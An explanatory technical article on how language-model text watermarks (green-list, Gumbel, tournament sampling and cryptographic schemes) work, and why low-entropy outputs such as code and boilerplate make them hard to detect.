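# How well text watermarks can be detected in low-entropy and adversarial language model outputs

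## How text watermarks work and why they depend on free word choice

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider of a language model hides in the model's choice of words. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone who holds the watermark key, the secret value used to create the pattern, can check a passage and work out how likely it is that the model produced it. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, it remains when people copy the text and weakens when they rewrite it.

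In a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a watermarking prototype that he and an OpenAI engineer had developed for the company's GPT models. He wanted to make it harder to pass off machine text as human in student plagiarism, propaganda (such as a flood of blog comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine) and forgeries of a person's writing style meant to incriminate them. Most of the harmful uses he could think of required hiding the model's involvement, so he concluded that a watermark would work against most misuse at once. A few months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) published *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which introduced the scheme that most later work builds on or uses for comparison. Their concerns included social engineering, election manipulation by bots, fake news,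 and cheating on essays and coding assignments. *Recital 133* of the EU's AI Act gives similar reasons, including manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. The EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which announced a watermark for the company's Claude models.

Providers could trace text without a watermark by storing every output and searching the archive, but this would greatly reduce users' privacy. They could also train a classifier to recognise machine style. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) points out that such classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar material, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and depend on differences between human and machine prose that may shrink as models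 improve. A watermark avoids these problems because the provider adds the evidence in advance, though only where more than one wording was possible.

### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 or more of them. At each step the model computes a next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt can yield different answers. A temperature setting makes the distribution flatter or more peaked before the draw.

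The draw has more room in some texts than in others. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could easily continue with "overcast" or "grey", and it makes no difference to most readers which one appears. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good continuation. A line of code is much like the sum. Once a programmer has typed the opening of a standard loop over an array, the language's grammar and the variable names already in use determine most of what follows.

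Entropy measures this difference. Claude Shannon's standard formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible next tokens, each with probability p. If four adjectives about the weather are equally likely and nothing else is possible, the entropy is 2 bits. If "4" has a 99 percent probability after the arithmetic sum and a single other token has the remaining 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Text is low-entropy if the model's choice was similarly predictable for most of its tokens.

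When Aaronson discussed the archive of stored outputs, he considered the extreme case of a model that prints the first hundred prime numbers. Finding that list in the archive doesn't prove where another copy came from, because anyone who writes out those primes produces the same list. A watermark can't identify the list's source either, for the same reason.

### The green-list watermark, step by step

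The scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues changes the probabilities slightly before each draw. In the version with a secret key, it works as follows:

1. Take the last few tokens of the text so far, combine them with the watermark key, and put them through a hash function. This is a procedure that turns any input into a number that looks random but comes out the same whenever the input is the same.
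2. Use that number to start a random number generator, and let the generator split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the raw score of every green token. (Models produce raw scores, or logits, first and convert them to probabilities afterwards.)
4. Convert the scores to probabilities and draw the next token as usual.

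The new token then joins the context, which changes the hash and produces a new pair of lists for the next position. A word such as "grey" may be green after one phrase and red after another, so a reader cannot spot the pattern by looking for words the model overuses.

Adding δ to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by e^δ before the probabilities are scaled back to a total of 1. With δ = 2, a common choice in the paper, the factor is about 7.4. If two adjectives are equally likely and only one is green, the green one's chance rises from 50 percent to 88 percent. In the sum, suppose "4" has a 99 percent chance and is on the red list, while the 1 percent alternative is on the green list. The same δ raises the alternative only to about 7 percent, so the model still picks "4" 93 times in 100. A token that starts at 99.9 percent is still picked more than 99 times in 100, whatever its colour.

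Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a stricter rule that banned red tokens outright, but dropped it because it could forbid "Obama" after "Barack". The softer rule preserves the quality of predictable text by leaving it almost unmarked.

Detection does not require the model at all. The detector goes through the passage with the key, rebuilds the green list at each position, and counts how many tokens fall on it. A person who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about γ of the time, by luck. The z-score expresses how far the count lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

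z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. The paper's opening example is a 36-token passage from OPT-6.7B, an openly available model, with γ = 0.25. An unmarked text of that length should contain 0.25 × 36 = 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6. The passage contained 28, so z = (28 − 9) / 2.6 ≈ 7.3 (7.4 in the paper). The probability of such a count by chance is around one in ten trillion, so a couple of sentences were enough to detect the watermark.

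The watermark is harder to detect if 30 of the 36 tokens are forced, as they might be in a short function or a set form of words. The forced tokens land on the green list at the ordinary rate of one in four, which gives 7.5 on average. Even if all six free tokens are green, the total is only 13.5 and z is about 1.7. Roughly one unmarked passage in 24 scores that high. The forced tokens carry no evidence but still count towards T, and their random colours obscure the evidence from the six free tokens. A longer passage can make up for this, and a theorem in the same paper shows how the rate depends on entropy.

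### False alarms and missed passages

A detector flags a text as watermarked when its z-score exceeds a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of watermarked passages that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked passages that it flags. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of z = 4, which in theory gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

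The detection rate and the false positive rate mean little separately, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first and report the detection rate at that level, so two results are directly comparable only if the levels match. Dathathri and colleagues, for instance, report detection at a false positive rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, compared with about three at a rate of 3 in 100,000.

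A stricter detection threshold misses more watermarked passages, especially when the watermark is weak. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model continue news-like articles for about 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green. With a bias of δ = 2, they detected 98.4 percent of the passages at a threshold of z = 4 and 97.8 percent at z = 5. With the weaker bias of δ = 1, the figures were 76.7 and 50.4 percent. Low entropy weakens a watermark in much the same way as a small δ does, so a detection rate measured at a lenient false positive rate can make a watermark look more reliable on low-entropy text than it would be under a stricter one.

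The theoretical false positive rate also assumes that each token's colour is an independent draw, which isn't true in repetitive text. The same context always produces the same green list, so if a phrase happens to be green once, it is green every time it recurs. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had checked false positives on only about 500 texts. They ran 100,000 Wikipedia passages through detectors with ten different keys, a million tests for each configuration, and found many more false alarms than the z-test predicts. One unwatermarked passage consisted largely of repeated formatting, and the test put the probability of its score arising by chance at 10⁻²¹.

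Their repair replaces the bell-curve approximation, which fails on short texts, with an exact binomial calculation. The detector also counts each combination of context and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended. With both changes, the observed rate matched the theoretical one for every scheme that hashes at least one preceding token. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a watermark designed to be found inside longer documents, also uses a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages for its checks. The repair is especially important for templates and boilerplate, because they give the watermark few free choices and, without the repair, are also the human texts most at risk of a false accusation.

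### Watermarks that leave the probabilities alone

A distortion-free watermark leaves the next-token distribution unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. A token with a 30 percent chance of being chosen keeps that chance, but the key replaces the random number generator that determines when the token is chosen.

Green-list watermarks do not have this property, because δ shifts some probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones even on average. Aaronson's prototype was designed to have it, as were the watermarks now used in Google's Gemini and in Claude. Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random as ever for the players, but someone who knows pi can later look at the record of the game and tell that the moves came from its digits.

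Distortion-free watermarks also depend on entropy. If anything, the dependence is plainer for them, since they may not alter the token probabilities and so cannot influence the choice when one token has all the probability. Dathathri and colleagues, who built Google's watermark, state that it cannot pick out better-scoring tokens when the model almost always returns the same response. They name text length and entropy as the two main influences on detection. They add that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human preferences can narrow the distribution further.

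An early experiment showed how much low entropy could weaken detection. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) tested their scheme on two plain text-completion models and on Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. On the plain models, they could reliably detect the watermark in as few as 35 tokens at a false positive rate of 1 percent, even after random edits had corrupted 40 to 50 percent of the text. They detected it in only about a quarter of Alpaca's answers to typical user requests, although the answers were unedited and had a median length of around 100 tokens. They attribute the difference to the lower entropy of the answers. Alpaca is small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about any particular product today. But the Alpaca test is the more realistic one, because people use chatbots to answer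 requests far more than to continue news articles.

### The warning of 2023 and the misuse cases

Before they present any algorithm, Kirchenbauer and colleagues devote a short section to low-entropy sequences. They show two examples, the sentence about the quick brown fox and a one-line loop that adds up an array, and ask whether a human or a machine wrote them. They write that determining this is "fundamentally hard because these sequences have low entropy." People and models complete such prompts in similar or identical ways, so there may be no difference to find. A watermark that forced a difference would also have to insert unexpected tokens, which damages the text.

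Their results confirm the warning, even on news prose, where entropy is fairly high. The detector missed about eight of the roughly 500 passages in the main test at δ = 2. All the misses were in the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, where the miss rate was about 6 percent. Among the paper's printed examples, a continuation of an article about the Bee Gees scored z = 12.7, but the low-entropy passages scored much lower. An ice hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format scored 2.4, well below the detection threshold. An interview with a football player, which the model had evidently memorised and reproduced nearly word for word, scored −1.1, slightly below the average for unmarked text.

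Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected predictable text to be a limited problem, because a predictable stretch does no harm if the passage as a whole has enough entropy. That is true of an essay with a few set phrases, but it helps much less when the entire output is predictable. Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, still describe coding as particularly challenging to watermark. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about models that have gone through instruction tuning or training on human feedback, which include practically every chatbot on the market.

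Watermarks may be weakest in some of the uses that prompted their development. Kirchenbauer and colleagues list cheating on coding assignments among the abuses that call for a watermark, but a line of code is also one of their two examples of text that is hard to watermark. They also suggest that a provider could turn the watermark on only for users who behave suspiciously, which assumes that it works on the kinds of text those users request. Long propaganda articles probably allow enough free word choice for a watermark to work, but for many of the other uses this is an open question.

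How well a watermark can be detected depends on the kind of output. In code and mathematics, correctness determines many of the tokens. Formulaic text, such as form letters, stock phrases and memorised passages, is predictable by convention, and a fraudster's messages may well follow a template. Refusals, in which a safety-trained model politely declines a request, are harmless in themselves, but they show how far training can narrow a model's wording.

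Jailbroken answers, which a user has manipulated a model into giving although its developers trained it to refuse, are harder to classify by entropy. Such an answer might be a long, freely worded story or a rigid piece of code, and we cannot simply infer its entropy from that of the refusal it replaced. Aaronson's argument about concealment also applies less well to these cases, because a person who wants a working program or a set of instructions may use the answer privately and never publish anything for a detector to examine.

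Editing can weaken a watermark after the model has generated the text. Aaronson expected his watermark to survive small insertions and deletions, but conceded that a paraphrase by another AI system would defeat it. People who need to hide where a text came from have the strongest motive to paraphrase it, and they have fewer marked words to remove if the text was predictable to begin with.

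## Theory: how entropy sets the amount of text a detector needs

A watermark detector adds up a little evidence from each token and compares the total with the random variation expected in unmarked text. The evidence grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the random variation grows with the square root of that number. Any watermark that leaves some signal in the average token therefore becomes detectable once the text is long enough. The length needed depends on the strength of that average signal, which in turn depends on the next-token distributions from which the model generated the text.

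Researchers have derived a formula for the signal per token in each of the three main kinds of watermark: the green list, Aaronson's method (usually called the Gumbel method, after the probability distribution it uses), and tournament sampling, which Google uses in SynthID-Text, the watermark in Gemini. Each formula gives zero for a forced token, meaning one the model gave a probability of 1.

An example from Raschka's (2026) slides on Claude's watermark makes the three easier to compare. After "The weather today is cold and", a model gives "grey" a probability of 0.50, "overcast" 0.30, "gloomy" 0.15 and "cloudy" 0.05.

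### Spike entropy and the green list

To predict how many green tokens a text will contain, Kirchenbauer and colleagues defined a quantity called spike entropy:

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m pₖ)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and m is a constant that depends on the watermark's settings. The probabilities alone would sum to 1, but the denominator reduces each one, and it reduces large ones most. S is therefore lowest, at 1/(1 + m), when one token has all the probability, and close to 1 when thousands of tokens share it evenly.

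The discount comes from a limit on how far a boost can raise a token. Suppose that token k is green, so that its weight grows by the factor α = e^δ. The software then divides by the new total, which includes the boosted weight of k itself. A token that starts near zero can grow almost in full proportion, and a token that starts at 100 percent cannot grow at all. On average a share γ of the remaining probability is green too, and averaged over the random lists, the new probability of k is at least

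α pₖ / (1 + (α − 1)γ + (α − 1)(1 − γ)pₖ)

Token k is green with probability γ. Multiplying the expression by γ and adding it up over all tokens gives a lower bound on the chance that the next token is green. Adding that up over a text of T tokens, with an average spike entropy of S*, gives the theorem:

expected number of green tokens ≥ T × S* × γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

The constant in the spike entropy is m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ).

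With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, m is about 0.76 and the factor multiplying S* is about 0.88. A forced token has the minimum spike entropy, 1/1.76 or about 0.568. Multiplying that by 0.88 gives an expected green fraction of 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, so the token doesn't help the detector. When the probability is spread evenly over thousands of tokens, S is practically 1 and an average of 88 percent of tokens are green, the most this bias can produce.

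The news-like passages in the main test of Kirchenbauer and colleagues had an average spike entropy of 0.807. At that entropy, the theorem gives an average of at least 142 green tokens in 200. Unmarked text would average 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so 142 corresponds to a z-score of about 6. The actual average was 159.5, a z-score of 8.4. The bound is exact at the lowest and highest possible spike entropy but below the true value in between. For the four weather words, the bound on the chance of a green token is 70 percent, while the average over all sixteen ways of colouring the words is 77 percent.

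The bound also applies only to the average score, so a single passage can score far from it. The memorised football interview that scored −1.1 had a spike entropy of 0.58, barely above the minimum. The Bee Gees article had a only slightly higher spike entropy, 0.68, but scored 12.7 against a bound of 2.8.

The bound gives only a weak watermark signal for low-entropy text. In *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted a distribution to watermarked low-entropy texts and obtained an average spike entropy of 0.608. With that value and the same settings, the bound gives about 107 green tokens in 200 and a z of 1. They calculated that the standard test would miss 84 percent of such passages even at a threshold of z = 2, which wrongly flags about 2.3 percent of unmarked text.

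Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested what they call something of a worst case, in which two models answered 50,000 trivia questions in five to ten tokens each. The models always chose their top-scoring token, so the watermark could either do nothing or change the answer. The watermarked answers had average z-scores of 0.40 and 0.26, against roughly zero without the watermark, and the share of exactly correct answers fell by nearly four percentage points in both models. The bias was too weak to leave usable evidence but strong enough to spoil some answers about which the models were moderately sure.

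### One free token in ten

Suppose that one token in ten has a spike entropy of 0.807, the average in the news test, and that the other nine are forced. This is a reasonable model of predictable text, because in the distribution that Lu and colleagues fitted, only 24 of 200 tokens had a spike entropy above 0.695, and those 24 averaged 0.82.

A text made entirely of free tokens needs about 90 of them to reach an expected z of 4. By the theorem, about 64 of the 90 will be green, compared with 45 in unmarked text. The surplus of 19 tokens is about four times the standard deviation for unmarked text, which is 4.7.

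In the mixed text, those 90 free tokens are spread over a passage of 900. The surplus is still 19, because the 810 forced tokens are green half the time, as in unwatermarked text. But the standard deviation for 900 tokens is 15, so z drops to 1.3. Getting z back to 4 takes about 9,000 tokens, or 900 lines of code at ten tokens per line, which gives a surplus of 190 and a standard deviation of 47.

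If the detector could pick out the free tokens and count only those, it would need only 900 tokens of mixed text. It would find the same surplus of 19 among the same 90 tokens, with the original standard deviation of 4.7.

The difference between 9,000 and 900 tokens follows from two formulas. Let T be the number of tokens in the text, f the share that are free, and g the amount by which a free token's chance of being green exceeds one half, here 0.21. The test that counts every token has z = 2fg√T, so it reaches z = 4 at T = 4/(f²g²). The test that counts only the fT free tokens has z = 2g√(fT), so it reaches z = 4 at T = 4/(fg²). Reducing f from 1 to one tenth multiplies the first length by 100 and the second by 10, because forced tokens dilute the signal and add noise in the first test but only increase the amount of text needed to collect enough free tokens in the second.

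At these lengths, the average passage just reaches the threshold, so about half of all passages still fall below it. Catching about 98 in 100 takes a little over twice as much text, or 200 free tokens. In mixed text, that means 2,000 tokens for the selective test and 20,000 for the ordinary one.

### The Gumbel method

Aaronson's distortion-free method picks each token in three steps:

1. From the watermark key and the last few tokens, the software computes a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
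2. It raises each token's number to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability.
3. It outputs the token with the largest result.

Suppose the numbers are 0.40 for "grey", 0.85 for "overcast", 0.60 for "gloomy" and 0.90 for "cloudy". Then "grey" gets 0.40² = 0.16, "overcast" gets 0.85 to the power 3.3, or 0.58, "gloomy" gets 0.03 and "cloudy" gets 0.90²⁰ = 0.12. The output is "overcast" because it has the highest result. "Cloudy" had the highest number, but its low probability reduced its result to below that of "overcast".

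The rule preserves the model's probabilities exactly. Ranking tokens by U^(1/p), largest first, is the same as ranking them by −log(U)/p, smallest first. If the U values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, −log(U)/p is exponentially distributed with mean 1/p, which is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 20 for a token with probability 0.05. Each token's chance of having the smallest value is exactly its p.

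The detector needs only the text and the key. It recomputes U for each token and adds up the scores −ln(1 − U). In unmarked text, U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per token. Tokens in watermarked text tend to have higher values of U, and so higher scores. In the example, "overcast" scores −ln(0.15), or 1.9. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) reports that OpenAI implemented the method internally, and many later studies use it as a baseline.

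The size of the effect depends on how many tokens could plausibly have been chosen. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, gives the probability that the chosen token's number is at most x as Σ p x^(1/p). For a forced token, this is x, the same as for unmarked text. For two equally likely tokens, it is x² because the chosen token is the one with the higher of two random numbers, and the average score rises to 1.5. For the four weather words, the average score is about 1.9. *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel--Max Watermark Proportions* (2026) likewise states that the distribution of the chosen token's number differs from that of unmarked text whenever the most likely token has a probability below 1.

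In his 2022 talk, Aaronson said he could prove an upper limit on the number of tokens needed, as a function of average entropy. Lattimore gives this limit as on the order of log(1/ε)/H² tokens, where H is the average entropy per token and ε is the acceptable error rate.

The required length scales with 1/H² for the same reason as in the green-list example. The average score exceeds 1 by an amount roughly proportional to the entropy H, so after n tokens the total excess is about nH. The random variation in the total is about √n. The excess exceeds this variation when n is around 1/H², so halving the entropy quadruples the required length. The error rate matters much less because the length depends only on its logarithm, so lowering it from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the length.

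If every token is free and is an even choice between two words, a text needs 64 tokens for its total score to be four standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text. If nine tokens in ten are forced, as in the one-in-ten example, it needs 6,400 tokens, or 640 if the detector skips the forced ones. For ordinary GPT prose, Aaronson found that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

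### Whether a better score can avoid the square

*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) derived the score that uses the same numbers most efficiently under stated conditions. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) explains that such a score is optimal for the worst case within a class of distributions in which no token is too close to certain. The experiments in that paper set the margin at 0.2, which means the most likely token has a probability of at most 80 percent. Many tokens in code and set phrases exceed that limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

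Lattimore dropped this condition and found that the required length depends on how the uncertainty is spread through the text. Suppose first that every token is nearly certain, with the same small probability β of an alternative. An alternative is then chosen only when its number U is extremely close to 1. Lattimore's score, based on 1/√(1 − U) up to a cap, gives these rare events far more weight than Aaronson's logarithm does. As a result, the required length grows roughly as 1/β rather than 1/β².

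Suppose instead that a share β of the tokens are even choices between two words and the rest are forced, as in the one-in-ten example. The winning numbers are now only moderately high, and the random numbers of the forced tokens make them hard to detect. Lattimore's score still needs about 1/β² tokens. If the detector can also use a rough helper model to identify and skip nearly certain tokens, the required length falls to about 1/β.

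Lattimore proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no distortion-free scheme of the same general type can improve on the square if the detector has no access to the model, so the square is not a weakness of this particular score. The proof assumes that the next-token distributions are drawn independently from a common source that favours no particular token. Real language is more regular than that. For example, anyone who has seen some code can guess which symbol follows "for (i=0". A detector that weights tokens by their entropy uses the same kind of regularity.

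A separate and simpler bound applies even to a detector that has the model. The text must be at least ln(1/(4ε))/H tokens long, with H measured in natural logarithms, so no length is enough when H is zero. If one token in ten is an even two-way choice and the rest are forced, and both error rates must stay below 1 percent, no distortion-free scheme of this type can work with fewer than about 46 tokens.

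These results concern growth rates, so they may not show which detector is best at practical text lengths. In brief tests, Lattimore found that the new score beat Aaronson's on artificial distributions, as the theory predicts, but did slightly worse on real language.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text is also distortion-free, but it chooses the token through a knockout tournament. Dathathri and colleagues describe it with three rounds:

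1. The software computes a seed from the watermark key and the last four tokens. From the seed it gives every token in the vocabulary one random bit, 0 or 1, for each round.
2. It draws eight candidates from the model's next-token distribution. The same token can appear several times.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher bit for round one goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
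4. The four winners meet in round two, where the second set of bits decides, and the last two meet in round three. The final winner becomes the next token.

In Raschka's example, "grey" has the bits 1, 0, 1, "overcast" has 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" has 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" has 1, 0, 0. Suppose the draw produces "grey" four times, "overcast" twice and the other two words once each. Round one compares the first bits. "Grey" beats "overcast" in one pair, and another pair is "grey" against "grey". The other two pairs are ties decided by a toss, with "grey" winning against "cloudy" and "overcast" against "gloomy". Round two compares the second bits, so "overcast" beats one "grey", while the other pair is again "grey" against "grey". In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" because its third bit is 1 and that of "overcast" is 0.

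The detector later recomputes the three bits of "grey" at this position and finds two 1s, whereas unmarked text would average 1.5. It averages the bits over all tokens and rounds, then compares the average with a threshold.

The signal from the first round follows from a short calculation. Two independent draws from the distribution produce the same token with probability C = Σp², which statisticians call the collision probability. In that case there is nothing to choose, and the winner's bit is 1 half the time. With probability 1 − C the two tokens differ, and the winner's bit is 1 unless both have a 0, which gives three chances in four. Together,

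chance of a 1 = ½C + ¾(1 − C) = ½ + ¼(1 − C)

The gain over unmarked text is therefore (1 − C)/4, where C = Σp². A forced token has C = 1 and so no gain. Two equally likely tokens give a gain of 0.125, and the weather words, with C = 0.365, give 0.159. The gain is always below 0.25. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that gives the same result without drawing candidates. In a round where tokens with a 1 have a total probability of q, the shortcut multiplies the probability of each such token by 2 − q and that of every other token by 1 − q. This raises the total probability of the tokens with a 1 by q(1 − q), which averages a quarter of 1 − C over random bits.

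### Why more rounds bring less and less

Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence but leaves a more concentrated distribution for the next one. With two equally likely words, the first round has an even chance of favoring one, which changes their probabilities to 75 and 25 percent. On average, C rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the expected gain falls from 0.125 in the first round to 0.109 in the second. Feng and colleagues use the rounds to embed two separate signals in the same text, and treat each token's entropy as a budget that the signals must share.

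Chen and colleagues measured the effect on two openly available models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Entropy and signal fell from round to round, as the theory predicts. They then weakened every round by mixing 80 percent of the watermarked distribution with 20 percent of the distribution from before the round. This left more entropy for the later rounds, and detection improved. For passages of 150 tokens, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detection rate rose from 75.1 to 79.7 percent on the smaller model and from 73.1 to 78.8 percent on the larger. Extra rounds could also reduce detection. At full strength, with 250 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, the larger model's detection rate fell from 85.5 percent with 25 rounds to 83.2 percent with 30.

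The detector can make up for some of this by using a weighted average that gives early rounds more influence than late ones, which *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes for SynthID-Text. Dathathri and colleagues describe a stronger version with more than two competitors per match, which somewhat reduces text quality. This version does not help with forced tokens, because every competitor is then the same token.

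The table compares the average signal from one token under the three rules, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 for the green list.

| Next-token distribution | Green list: chance of green | Gumbel: average score | Tournament, first round: chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One forced token | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two tokens, 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.05 | 0.505 |
| Two tokens, 50% each | 0.69 | 1.50 | 0.625 |
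| The four weather words | 0.77 | 1.89 | 0.66 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because its columns use different units and a full tournament combines many rounds. In direct tests, Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel watermark at the same text length, especially at lower temperatures, which reduce entropy. The difference was smaller when entropy was high. A better sampling rule can therefore recover some of the detectability lost at low entropy.

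### What the theory assumes and where real text departs from it

The green lists and random numbers repeat when a phrase recurs, but the calculations treat them as independent across positions. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) shows that in the Gumbel method, a token gets the same score each time it follows the same context. These repetitions therefore add no evidence.

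The usual remedies for repetition also reduce the number of tokens a detector can use. One is to count each repeat only once. Dathathri and colleagues instead switch the watermark off whenever the last four tokens have already served as a context in the same response. A program or form letter that repeats its own patterns therefore has fewer usable tokens than its full length. The 9,000 tokens in the worked example would have to exclude such repeats.

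The figure of 900 also depends on the detector being able to identify which tokens were free. It usually receives the answer without the prompt, which may have determined much of the answer. If a user asks for a poem in which every line starts with a given word, that word looks like a free choice to anyone who has only the poem. A helper model can estimate the entropy from the text, and Lattimore shows that this need not raise the false positive rate. The detector has to set each token's weight before using the token's score, and it has to calculate the threshold for those weights. Bad estimates then reduce detection power but do not cause extra false alarms.

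The detector must also have the right key. A provider that uses several keys has to test each one and require stronger evidence, because each additional test is another chance for a false alarm. This takes only a little more text, since the extra amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of keys.

Finally, the theory assumes that the detector receives the exact tokens the model generated. Editing breaks this assumption, and changing one token affects both its own score and the scores of the next few tokens, whose seeds depend on it. Unedited text can break it too, because people copy the text as characters, and the tokenizer that converts it back may split some words differently.

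Feng and colleagues measured the damage for Bileve, an earlier scheme that hides a digital signature in a text and needs the tokens to match exactly. The signature was valid for all the unedited texts when checked on the stored tokens, but for only 8.9 percent of them after conversion to characters and back. Watermarks that hash only a few preceding tokens recover much better, because the two token sequences line up again after a few tokens. But even small losses of this kind matter when a text has few free tokens.

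A high score is strong evidence of a watermark, whatever the text's entropy. A low score may mean that the text is unmarked, or that it is marked but the model had too little choice of words for the watermark to be detected. Lattimore's detector therefore returns either "watermarked" or "unknown". To rule out a watermark, it would need a reliable lower bound on the text's entropy, which may be close to zero for code or boilerplate.

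## Theory: what cryptographers have proved possible when entropy is low

A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average over all keys, but a provider uses the same key for many answers, and those answers together can reveal the watermark. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model outputs random strings of zeros and ones, and the watermark picks one string as its key and returns it every time. A single answer looks exactly like the model's own, so the scheme is distortion-free, but anyone who asks twice will notice the repetition. Aaronson's method has a milder form of this problem, because it reuses the same random numbers whenever the same few tokens recur.

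*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a stricter goal, undetectability, which means that no efficient test can tell the watermarked model from the original without the key. The tester may send many prompts, choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and also query the original model. "Efficient" means that the tester's work grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter λ, which is roughly the length of the key. An undetectable watermark cannot reduce quality in any way that an efficient benchmark could measure, because the benchmark would then distinguish the two models.

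### Why undetectability requires entropy

The proofs use the entropy of a single answer, which Christ and colleagues call empirical entropy. It is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives that answer, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. The model's ordinary entropy is the average empirical entropy of its answers.

A model can have at most 1,024 answers of 10 bits or less to a given prompt. A tester who sends the prompt often enough can measure how frequently each one appears. To make these answers recognisable with the key, a watermark must produce some more often than the original model does and others less often, which the tester would notice. Christ and colleagues prove that if a watermark marks answers with at most t bits, and almost never flags text written without the key, a tester can expose it with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t, which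 is easily feasible at 10 bits but impossible in practice at 100.

A provider cannot watermark a fully determined answer, which has zero bits of entropy, because doing so would require either changing the answer or flagging everyone who writes it as having used the model.

High average entropy does not guarantee that a model's output can be watermarked. Christ and colleagues describe a model that nearly always gives the same fixed reply but occasionally produces a very long random string. The long strings can make the average entropy arbitrarily high, but the fixed reply still cannot carry a watermark.

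Their own scheme translates tokens into binary digits, about 17 per token for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277, and generates the text digit by digit:

1. The software generates the opening of the answer with ordinary randomness and adds up its empirical entropy until the total reaches λ bits.
2. It combines this opening with the key to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each later digit.
3. It outputs a 1 if that number is no higher than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

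Two answers almost never share an opening with λ bits of entropy, so the numbers do not repeat. An answer that never reaches λ bits gets no watermark. The detector tries every possible opening and adds up scores much like those of the Gumbel method.

The detector's threshold is λ standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. This makes false alarms extremely rare but requires a lot of text. With λ = 128 and 1.7 bits of entropy per token, an average text reaches the threshold at about 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. A threshold of four standard deviations would reduce this to about 200 tokens, plus 75 for the opening. A detector that tries many openings would need a somewhat higher threshold. As with the Gumbel method, text with a tenth of the entropy per token would need to be a hundred times as long after the opening.

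Christ and colleagues found that the empirical entropy of popular models' answers grows roughly in proportion to length, so a natural-language answer usually has enough entropy for their guarantee if it is long enough. The guarantee also requires a long stretch of text to remain unchanged, so scattered edits can defeat it.

### Codes that look random

Engineers protect messages against scattered errors with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy. The simplest repeats each digit, so that 010 becomes 000111000, and the receiver takes a majority vote in each group of three. Anyone can see this pattern, so it would give a watermark away. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, introduced codes whose codewords look like coin flips to anyone without the key. A watermark needs only one message, "marked", and uses a fresh codeword each time. Their main construction,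 slightly simplified, works as follows:

1. The provider secretly chooses many small groups of positions in a string of n digits. The group size grows with the logarithm of n.
2. To make a codeword, the software draws a random string in which every group contains an even number of 1s.
3. It flips some of the digits at random, which hides the pattern.
4. The detector counts the groups that still have an even number of 1s. In an unrelated string about half of them do, and in a codeword more than half.

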